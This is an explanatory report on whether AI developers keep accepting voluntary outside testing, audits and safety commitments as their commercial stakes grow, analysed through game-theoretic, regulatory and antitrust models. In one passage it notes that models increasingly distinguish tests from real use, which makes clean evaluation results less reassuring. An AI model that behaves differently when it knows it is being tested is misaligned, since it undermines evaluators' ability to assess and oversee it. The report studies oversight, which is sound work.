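# Whether AI developers keep cooperating with voluntary oversight as commercial stakes rise

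## The voluntary arrangements and what makes them costly

Voluntary oversight of AI means outside testing, disclosure or review that a developer accepts without being legally required to. It mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A few companies build these systems, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and Google DeepMind. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, found that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices law.

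Much of what outsiders know about the dangers of these systems therefore depends on companies' consent. Companies may consent less readily as the commercial stakes grow, meaning the revenue, market position and investment that a developer risks by delaying or limiting a system or disclosing its dangers. Those stakes have grown very fast. Anthropic's revenue, for example, was about thirteen times as high in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025.

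### What developers do by consent

Under an early access agreement, a developer lets a government institute or another evaluator test a model before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models under voluntary agreements with developers. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and share the results while the developer can still change the model or its safeguards.

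Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The number of companies with such a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It provides for regular risk reports, with rules on what Anthropic may redact and how it selects outside reviewers, and an appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic wrote the first version in September 2023 and has since revised it several times on its own authority.

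Some developers promise not to train or release a model until certain conditions are met. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive Dario Amodei said that the company would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is broad but includes no test, capability or date, so an outsider could not easily tell whether Anthropic had broken it.

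Finally, a developer can admit outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Leading developers accepted outside auditors in principle in a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. Anthropic has gone further on its own by agreeing to take embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi notes from the company's plans for its share sale that Anthropic will accept the evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the industry slows down with it.

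Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit depth. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more non-public material and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. Saying that a company has auditors can therefore mean anything from a short visit to something close to permanent inspection.

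### The cheap acts and the dear ones

The cost of compliance is what a developer gives up in money, time, secrecy or lead through one act of cooperation. Staff time is the smallest part of it. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic told investors that it earned over $6.6 million per employee in the past twelve months. If ten employees spent four weeks only helping outside testers, their time would be worth about $5 million at that rate, which is far above their pay. Safety work as a whole costs more. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls it "resource-intensive", and that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety in one sample week in July.

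Exposing secrets is a more serious worry, since an evaluator may see how a company trained its model or where its defences are weak. But companies in many industries already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers who test their security. Brundage and colleagues argue that similar arrangements would work here, such as letting a few auditors read a document on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Protecting secrets gets harder as audits get deeper, because higher levels of assurance require showing more information to more people.

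The harm from bad publicity is hard to estimate, partly because developers have a good deal of control over it. They usually grant testers access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Outsiders can seldom tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result, and as long as that is so, developers can invite testers in without much fear of bad publicity.

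A delayed release costs far more. In the draft prospectus that Wang and Soni describe, Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Over 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Releasing a weaker product on time also costs money. A developer can try to remove a dangerous skill, but the strong coding ability that customers pay for also makes a model useful to attackers.

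The most expensive step for a developer is to cancel a product or pull it from the market. Anthropic warned investors that it might discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Anthropic would still have to pay for computing in the meantime. It has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

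Publishing a framework costs little, and so does early access if the tests fit into the weeks before a planned launch. Audits cost more the deeper they go. Holding back a model is expensive almost by definition, and developers have often found a less expensive way to respond to a worrying test result. Bengio and colleagues recount in their 2025 update that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could not rule out that new models released that year might help someone make a biological weapon. All three companies added safeguards and released the models. That may well have been the right decision in each case, but these episodes show developers paying for safeguards rather than giving up a product.

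Testing may also be getting more burdensome for developers. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a clean result less reassuring, and Anthropic described this to investors as a significant limit on its ability to assess safety. Evaluators will probably need more time or deeper access to be as confident in their results as before.

### How far the stakes have risen

Annualized revenue, or run rate, is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. It makes a fast-growing company look larger than its revenue over the past year would, but AI companies and their investors quote it more than any other figure. OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, so its numbers come from executives and the press. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) gives the finance chief's figures, and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears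 $70B* (Axios, 2026) relies on unnamed sources for the latest one. Anthropic's numbers are more reliable because they come from the filings it made to sell shares. thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal for the 2025 total, and The Tech Portal gives the 2026 figures.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion, annualized | Company figure, unaudited |
| OpenAI | 2025 | over $20 billion, annualized | Company figure, unaudited |
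| OpenAI | late September 2026 | near $70 billion, annualized | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.6 billion, full year | From the draft prospectus |
| Anthropic | January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | From the amended filing; interim figures are ordinarily unaudited |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year | As above; the yearly rate is the quarter times four |

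The OpenAI figure for September deserves caution, but it fits what the company's president, Greg Brockman, said publicly. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that annualized revenue rose 70% in the third quarter over the quarter before. A rate near $70 billion would then imply about $41 billion a quarter earlier, consistent with mid-August press reports of more than $40 billion.

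Anthropic took in about $88 million in an average week in 2025 and about $1.3 billion in an average week in the third quarter of 2026. A safety test that causes a week of lost sales or slower growth now puts roughly fifteen times as much money at risk as the same test would have in 2025.

Yeni Şafak reports that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has kept its market lead for long, and cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months. Morningstar's data show that the price of AI text processing has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. A developer that delayed releasing a finished frontier model by four months would be selling it against free models that had roughly caught up.

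### What a four-week delay costs

Suppose a developer finishes a model that would lead the market for seven weeks, until a rival releases something better. The seven weeks are an assumption, chosen to match a market in which leads are short. If the developer waits d weeks for outside testing and the rival does not wait, a lead of L weeks shrinks to L − d, or to zero if d is larger than L. A four-week delay would therefore cut the lead to three weeks, a loss of about 57%, and a seven-week delay would eliminate it.

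A testing delay looks worse for a developer over several releases. Suppose two developers alternate, each releasing a model every fourteen weeks, so that each leads for seven weeks at a time. If one delays its whole schedule by four weeks for testing, it leads for three weeks in every fourteen, and its share of the time in front drops from 50% to 21%. If both delay by four weeks, each again leads half the time. This is the commercial logic behind Anthropic's position that slowing down has to be industry-wide.

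The cost of a delay depends on how much a lead is worth, which nobody outside the companies knows. If having the best model raises weekly revenue by 10%, losing four weeks at $1.3 billion a week would cost about $520 million, around a hundred times the $5 million of staff time. At Anthropic's average weekly revenue in 2025, the same delay would have cost about $35 million. The 10% is invented, and both estimates scale directly with it, but the ratio between them does not depend on it.

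Anthropic's recent revenue gives some evidence of what a developer loses by falling behind. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 45% in the third, which thezvi attributes partly to customers disliking several of its models and being impressed by a rival's new one. He also mentions seasonal effects and customers' trouble with data retention rules. Losing the lead seems to have slowed Anthropic's growth a great deal without driving away its existing customers, which suggests that the worked example is closer to the truth than the more pessimistic idea that a late model earns nothing.

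A month's delay would not threaten Anthropic's survival either. The Tech Portal puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion on 30 September, nearly twice the commitments that fall due within a year. A delay today would instead weaken Anthropic's competitive position, and perhaps the confidence of investors who have paid for very fast growth.

### What Anthropic told its investors

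Anthropic is now a listed company. It announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, which describes a company and its risks to prospective shareholders, and it filed publicly on 26 October 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97. OpenAI has not listed. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company has moved its offering to the first half of 2027 and is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

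A prospectus is useful evidence because a company that misleads investors in one can face lawsuits. Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risk factors, and several of the business risks it describes come from its own safety commitments. Safety measures, it wrote, "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". It also said that the returns on its safety spending are unclear and warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

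Anthropic also told investors that failing to manage safety could damage its brand and its results. In a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, it added that a serious incident at any developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on all of them. The incentives for and against caution are uneven, because a cautious company bears the cost of caution immediately, while the cost of an accident comes later, if at all, and is shared with competitors.

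These passages are decent evidence about Anthropic's incentives but poor evidence about what it will do, because lawyers draft risk factors to cover whatever might go wrong. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies planning to list commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

Going public usually exposes a company to shareholders who want growth, but Anthropic has built some protection against them. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have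 no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Public shareholders therefore cannot force the early release of a model by vote, but the founders could still choose to release one early, and thezvi notes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Pressure can also come from customers and business partners. Two customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon and Google are its shareholders, suppliers and competitors.

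### Why good behaviour so far may not carry over

Nearly all the experience with voluntary oversight of AI comes from companies that agreed to it when doing so required a fairly small commercial sacrifice. The transfer problem is whether findings made under those conditions still hold when compliance requires a larger one. A government institute might complete twenty smooth tests with willing developers and learn very little about whether a developer would still cooperate if the next test delayed a product worth billions.

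Part of the difficulty is a selection effect, in which the firms that volunteer are the ones for which volunteering is a small burden. Suppose ten developers are considering giving early access. Each would gain 5.5 units of benefit through a better reputation and warmer relations with government, but the burden rises in steps of 1, from 1 unit for the first developer to 10 for the tenth. Each volunteers if the benefit exceeds the burden, so the first five sign up and the other five stay away. An observer who studies the agreements finds that all five signatories keep their word, and might conclude that AI developers can be trusted to cooperate.

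If the stakes rise and every cost doubles, the five volunteers face costs of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and only the first two still gain by cooperating. Compliance among the volunteers falls from 100% to 40%. Across the whole industry it is 20%, because the developers who stayed away have even less reason to join than before. The observer counted correctly but was wrong to assume that all ten developers would behave at higher costs as the five volunteers had at low ones.

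The same thing can happen inside a single company. A developer that influences the timing and scope of its assessments can offer the models and questions least likely to cause it trouble, so even a long record of openness may consist of easy cases.

The example could be too gloomy. Some companies may volunteer because their leaders care about safety, and those companies might keep cooperating even when the sacrifice would deter others. Committed and opportunistic companies behave alike when cooperation requires little sacrifice, so only episodes in which cooperation hurts can distinguish them. The few such episodes on record are therefore much stronger evidence than the many easy ones.

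The benefit may also not stay at 5.5. If it doubled along with the costs, all five volunteers would stay. Customers might come to pay more for a model that outsiders have checked, and Anthropic told investors that it expects the market to reward trustworthy systems. Firms might also see a greater chance that a binding law will follow if voluntary compliance fails. Whether developers keep cooperating then depends on whether the burden of cooperating grows faster than the harm to a firm of being seen to stop.

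## Economic models of cooperation when stakes rise

Economists have long studied how rival firms keep an agreement that no court will enforce. Most of this work concerns cartels, groups of firms that hold prices above the competitive level. Economists usually conclude that a firm keeps its word if it would lose more from the agreement's collapse than it would gain by breaking it first. They call such a breach defection, a term that here covers breaking, quietly loosening or leaving a cooperative arrangement for private gain. The same reasoning applies to developers who promise to let outsiders test their models, although the public wants these promises to last, unlike cartels.

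### A repeated game between developers

Suppose a few developers each earn a profit of 10 every quarter as long as all of them wait for outside tests before releasing a model. A developer that skips the tests reaches customers first and earns 15 that quarter. Its rivals see this and stop waiting too. From the next quarter on, everyone earns 6, because rushed products sell for less and customers and governments trust none of the developers. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. A developer earns most in the quarter when it alone skips the tests, less when everyone waits, and least when no one does.

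Whether cheating pays depends on how much a developer cares about later profits. Economists measure this with a discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one unit of profit next quarter. If d is 0.8, a profit of 10 next quarter counts as 8 today, and the same profit a quarter later counts as 6.4. A developer that always cooperates has a stream of profits worth 10/(1 − d). One that defects has 15 now and a stream of 6 afterwards. Cooperation pays if

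10/(1 − d) ≥ 15 + 6d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9d, and therefore

d ≥ (15 − 10)/(15 − 6) = 5/9, or about 0.56

At d = 0.8, cooperating is worth 50 and defecting 39, so a developer that patient keeps its promise.

If every payoff is multiplied by fifteen, roughly the growth in Anthropic's weekly revenue since 2025, cooperating is worth 750 and defecting 585. The threshold for cooperation becomes (225 − 150)/(225 − 90), which is still 5/9, and any other multiplier cancels in the same way. The developer has fifteen times as much to gain by cheating but also fifteen times as much to lose if cooperation collapses, so higher stakes alone do not break cooperation in this model.

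This reassuring result rests on a weak assumption, that profits fall to 6 after cooperation collapses. When a cartel collapses, a price war wipes out everyone's profits. What a developer loses when its rivals stop submitting to safety tests is much less clear. If profits after the collapse were 9, the condition would be d ≥ 5/6, or about 0.83, and the developer with d = 0.8 would defect. If profits stayed at 10, no degree of patience would be enough. Nobody has measured post-collapse profits for AI developers, and the case for expecting voluntary oversight to last depends heavily on them.

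### What breaks cooperation

If only this quarter's payoffs grow, by a factor m, and everyone expects later quarters to be normal, a defector gains 5m today. From next quarter it loses 4 a quarter, and with a discount factor of d = 0.8 that loss is worth 4 × 0.8/0.2 = 16 today. Cooperation fails when 5m exceeds 16, which means this quarter's payoffs are more than 3.2 times normal.

Rotemberg and Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986) models a cartel whose firms see how strong demand is before they set prices. A temporary boom increases what a firm gains by undercutting the others, but not what it loses when they punish it later, because that loss depends on expected future demand. Firms are therefore most tempted to cheat when demand is high.

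A cartel can survive a boom, though. In their earlier working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), the firms lower their price just enough to remove the temptation to defect, and keep cooperating at a smaller profit. Cooperation disappears in a boom only if the firms must choose between the full monopoly price and full competition. Developers, too, can usually agree to a weaker arrangement. Suppose a surge multiplies this quarter's payoffs by 4, so that a developer would gain 20 by defecting and lose 16 later. If the developers agree to shorter tests for that quarter, with payoffs before the multiplier of 9 for cooperating and 12 for defecting, the gain from defecting falls to 12 and the arrangement survives. On this theory, a commercial boom should lead developers to weaken their tests and promises more often than to withdraw openly.

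The evidence for the theory is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner pointed to American railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement prices, which tended to fall when the economy was strong. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, which tested the theory on data from US manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. But prices in the industries with the highest profit margins did move against the business cycle, as the theory predicts.

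Cooperation is also harder to sustain among more firms. In the simplest price-setting version, a firm that undercuts its rivals takes the whole market for one period and earns nothing afterwards, so cooperation among N equal firms requires a discount factor d of at least 1 − 1/N. This threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. The frontier has few leading developers, which makes cooperation easier. But freely downloadable models are only months behind, and their makers have no reason to keep commitments they never made.

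A developer may also hope that nobody will notice. Suppose that it can defect for k quarters before its rivals react, earning 15 in each of them. The condition then becomes

d^k ≥ 5/9

With d = 0.8, a defection that lasts two quarters is still unprofitable, because 0.8 squared is 0.64, but one that lasts three quarters is profitable, because 0.8 cubed is about 0.51. New models bring in most of a developer's revenue, so a developer that skipped a test might already have sold a whole generation of them if its rivals took nine months to find out.

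Even if embedded evaluators cannot stop a developer from breaking a promise, they can shorten the time before others find out, and a short enough delay makes the breach unprofitable.

Cooperation can also collapse because of poor information, even when nobody has cheated. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model, firms cannot see one another's prices, so a firm whose sales fall cannot tell whether a rival has cheated or demand has dropped. To deter cheating, the firms must respond to low sales with price wars, even when the cause is a slump in demand. Similarly, a developer whose rival suddenly pulls ahead may not know whether the rival skipped safety work or had a better idea. Harsh punishment is unwise when cheating is this easy to misjudge, but mild punishment deters less.

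The discount factor, d, also falls if developers expect the race to end. Suppose a developer values next quarter's profits at 90% of today's, provided the competition is still going on. If it sees a 10% chance each quarter that some company will win outright, d is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it comes to see a 40% chance, d falls to 0.54, just under the threshold, and it defects, even if its belief is wrong. If everyone knew which quarter would be the last, cooperation would fail from the start. Nobody could punish a defector after the last quarter, so all would defect then. They would therefore have nothing to lose by defecting in the quarter before, and so on back to the present.

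Steady growth, by contrast, favors cooperation. If every payoff grows by a fraction g each quarter, future payoffs count for more, and d(1 + g) replaces d in the condition. A developer with d = 0.5 would defect in a stagnant market, but with growth of 20% a quarter its effective discount factor is 0.6 and it cooperates. If the developer expects growth to slow to 5%, its effective discount factor falls to 0.525 and it defects.

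A developer whose revenue has just multiplied may therefore be safer or riskier to rely on, depending on what it expects next. The risk is greatest when a company believes it has reached a peak, for example because its new AI model is far ahead of its rivals' and it expects them to catch up. Even after its recent slowdown, Anthropic is growing fast enough to support cooperation in this economic model, if it expects the growth to continue.

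### The threat of a law

So far only rivals have punished defectors. Governments can also do so, by passing a law if voluntary compliance fails. Economists who study pollution have modelled this threat in detail. In its simplest form, a firm complies voluntarily if

C < p × L

where C is the cost of compliance, p is the chance that a law will follow if the firm refuses, and L is what that law would cost it. The product p × L is the regulatory threat, expressed in money.

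In this model, a firm complies when the chance of a law exceeds C/L, the cost of compliance divided by the cost of the law. If compliance costs 2 and the law would cost 10, the threshold is 20%. At a 30% chance, the law's expected cost is 3, so the firm complies. If both costs double, the firm still complies, because compliance costs 4 and the law's expected cost is 6. As in the repeated game, scaling both costs equally doesn't change the decision. If the chance falls to 15%, the firm refuses at either scale, because the law's expected cost is 1.5 against a compliance cost of 2, or 3 against 4.

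Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, model a regulator and a firm bargaining over how much the firm will do. With a single firm, they found that some agreement always leaves both sides better off than the prospect of legislation, but its strength depends on how likely legislation is. In the example above, the regulator can ask for anything that costs the firm less than 3 when the chance of legislation is 0.3, but the limit falls to 1.5 when the chance is 0.15. The agreement can last as the threat that produced it fades, while requiring steadily less of the firm, so the number of signatures would not show the change.

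*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, describes firms that cut pollution before any regulator asks. Citizens who want a law must pay to organise a campaign, and firms can clean up just enough to make the campaign not worth its cost. The paper found that toxic chemical releases fell more in American states where membership of conservation groups had grown, which suggests that firms were responding to the threat. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that other scholars also think voluntary schemes work best when backed by a strong threat of regulation. A study of US environmental policy, summarised in Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, found that voluntary commitments did little to reduce emissions, whereas the threat of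 regulation reduced them significantly.

The threat of legislation usually applies to a whole industry. Dawson and Segerson (2003) point out in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* that this invites free-riding, because a firm that does nothing also escapes the law if enough others comply. Suppose a legislature will hold off if four of five AI developers comply, and that complying costs each developer 2 while not complying carries an expected loss of 3 from the law. If exactly three others comply, the next developer joins because doing so prevents the law. The fifth gains nothing by joining and stays out. If only two comply, no other developer has a reason to join, since one more would not be enough. The same threat can therefore produce four volunteers or none, depending on what each developer expects of the others.

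Companies can also lower the chance of a law by lobbying. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models that chance as the outcome of a lobbying contest between polluters and green groups. Politicians can change it too. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed the companies' safety concerns as a hoax and criticised the idea of guardrails on AI development, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. A developer that believed he meant this would think a strict federal law fairly unlikely, though it might still worry about state and foreign laws.

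The third and most serious complication is that a law also binds rivals. A developer that waits four weeks for testing while its rival does not can lose more than half of its time in the lead, but it loses none if a law makes both wait. The law then burdens the developer less than volunteering alone would (L is smaller than C), so even a law that was certain to pass would not persuade it to volunteer, and it might prefer the law. The threat of regulation can plausibly support cooperation that requires staff time or some loss of secrecy, but it is a poor tool for getting one company to give up a lead.

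### Races with one winner

The models above assume that the same firms interact repeatedly. Some people expect frontier AI to be different, because the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system might gain an irreversible advantage. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that situation in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

Each team in their model has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the system. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, in which case everyone gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds another team winning. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as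 a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by a gap g and chooses a safety level s. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − g, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − g. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e measures how much worse losing is than winning. The follower will therefore overtake whenever s is larger than g/e, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is g/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.1 and e = 1, the leader chooses 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. With e = 0.5 the chance is 80%, and with e = 0.1 the leader can be fully safe. If the teams are equally capable, neither takes any precautions.

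Commercial stakes can raise e even if the companies don't dislike each other. Suppose that avoiding disaster is worth 9 to a company whoever wins, and that winning brings an additional commercial prize worth 1. A loser in a safe world gets 9 out of a possible 10, so e is 0.1. If the prize grows to 9, a loser gets 9 out of 18 and e is 0.5. With a gap of 0.1, this raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 80%. Higher stakes did not matter in the repeated game because gains and losses grew together. Here the value of avoiding disaster stays at 9 while the prize grows, and the prize is mostly what a developer's investors have a claim on.

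In the model, the chance of disaster rises when there are more teams and, more surprisingly, when teams have more information. Suppose that two teams with e = 1 each have a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the gap between them is one third on average and the chance of disaster averages 67%, because teams that know the race is close take more risks. With five teams that don't know any team's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

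This is a problem for voluntary oversight, because published test results let rivals see how far a developer has got. In the repeated game, however, information about whether developers have kept their promises helps cooperation. The two models therefore have conflicting implications for disclosure unless an evaluator can report on conduct while keeping capabilities confidential. Outside testers can do that in principle, although a vague report is harder for readers to check.

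The race model is highly simplified. It has one round, one winner and a disaster that harms everyone, and each unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit. The present market looks more like the repeated game, since leads are short. But a developer may behave as if it were already in the one-round game if it expects recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones, to produce a decisive winner. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Dario Amodei based his September 2026 call for a slower industry partly on recursive self-improvement, which he thinks has begun to shorten the time between generations.

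Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield gave a more hopeful account in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while all three were working with OpenAI. They accepted that competition could push companies to spend too little on safety, but argued that the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, was too pessimistic a model. They called the race on safety a collective action problem, in which "each agent believes it is in their interest to defect" (quoted in Felstead, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). Such beliefs can change, and they listed five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared gain when they do, a small loss for a cooperator whose partners defect, a small advantage from defecting, and a large shared loss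 if everyone defects.

The repeated game shows how much the third item can matter. Suppose again that there are two developers and d = 0.8, and that one that cooperates while the other defects earns 4 in that quarter. Cooperating at the start is worth 50 if the other cooperates and 28 if it defects, while defecting is worth 39 and 30 in the same two cases. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff if the developer thinks there is more than about a 15% chance that its rival will cooperate. If being left behind for a quarter does much more damage, so that the cooperator's payoff is −10 instead of 4, the developer needs to think that chance is more than about 59%. Both developers would still prefer mutual cooperation, and the payoffs from defecting are unchanged, but the larger possible loss can be enough to stop them from cooperating. Anthropic's offer to slow down if the industry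 slows down with it is consistent with a company in this position, as are clauses that let a developer loosen its safeguards if a rival does.

Askell and colleagues also thought that customers, liability and regulation, among other things, already give companies reasons to be careful. They recommended joint research, more openness to oversight and better incentives to keep to standards. Their list is useful, but they didn't quantify these reasons, so readers can't use it to judge whether the reasons for care will outweigh the reasons for haste. They were writing when delaying a model cost far less than it does today.

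Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri address the worry about the number of teams in *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (2020). They model the race as a contest in which every team pays for research but only one wins. Weaker teams drop out, so the race should never have very many competitors. Governments could discourage it further by taxing AI and by buying systems on terms that reward cooperation. However, the race is harder to control when teams can win a valuable prize before reaching artificial general intelligence, and chatbots and coding assistants have turned out to be very valuable.

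In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues model developers who copy whichever strategy is doing best, and find that the timescale matters most. If the race can be won soon, companies that ignore safety win it at society's expense, and regulation is needed. If winning takes a long time, there is time for setbacks and penalties to hurt reckless companies. Regulation does not always help, because under some conditions the model favours more risk-taking. In this model, as in the repeated game, a race is more dangerous when developers expect it to be short.

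### What antitrust law allows

If cooperation is fragile because each developer fears being the only one to cooperate, the obvious remedy is a binding agreement with penalties, but antitrust law gets in the way. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually condemn some agreements among competitors, including those that fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, without considering their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

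An agreement to release models later, or to make them less capable, closely resembles a limit on output. Felstead analyzes four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, a developer stops work on a model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause similar work until adequate safeguards are in place.

| Version | What developers do | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
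|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone whether to pause, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to report failed tests to one another and pause together | Considerable; a court could well find it per se illegal |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor and pauses if the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed | Uncertain; it may work like a joint limit on output, but independent and objective tests give developers an argument for the rule of reason |
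| Pausing requirement | All obey a law that tells them to pause | None |

The legal risk is lowest when developers act alone or the state compels them, and highest when they bind one another, which is the arrangement that cooperation in the repeated game most depends on. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before it does. Felstead argues that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but that assisting presumably requires the rival's consent and might turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output.

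Antitrust law may not excuse an agreement between competitors because its motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not let firms argue that competition itself is harmful. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, cites the case as a reason why agencies and courts arguably cannot weigh safety benefits against lost competition at all. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes the opposite view in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the law protects them as restraints that serve a legitimate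 joint purpose.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on checkpoints at which a model with a certain dangerous ability would have to meet set safety conditions before further work. Holland & Knight, a law firm, says he also suggested limits on computing power, on training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that he asked for an antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss joint limits, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the idea within hours. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the companies needed no waiver to work together on safety.

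Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports the central claim that the companies unlawfully agreed to coordinate a slowdown. This is only an allegation, and general statements of support are weaker evidence of a deal than a signed contract. The suit still matters because it shows that a government decision not to prosecute would not fully protect the companies, since private plaintiffs can also sue.

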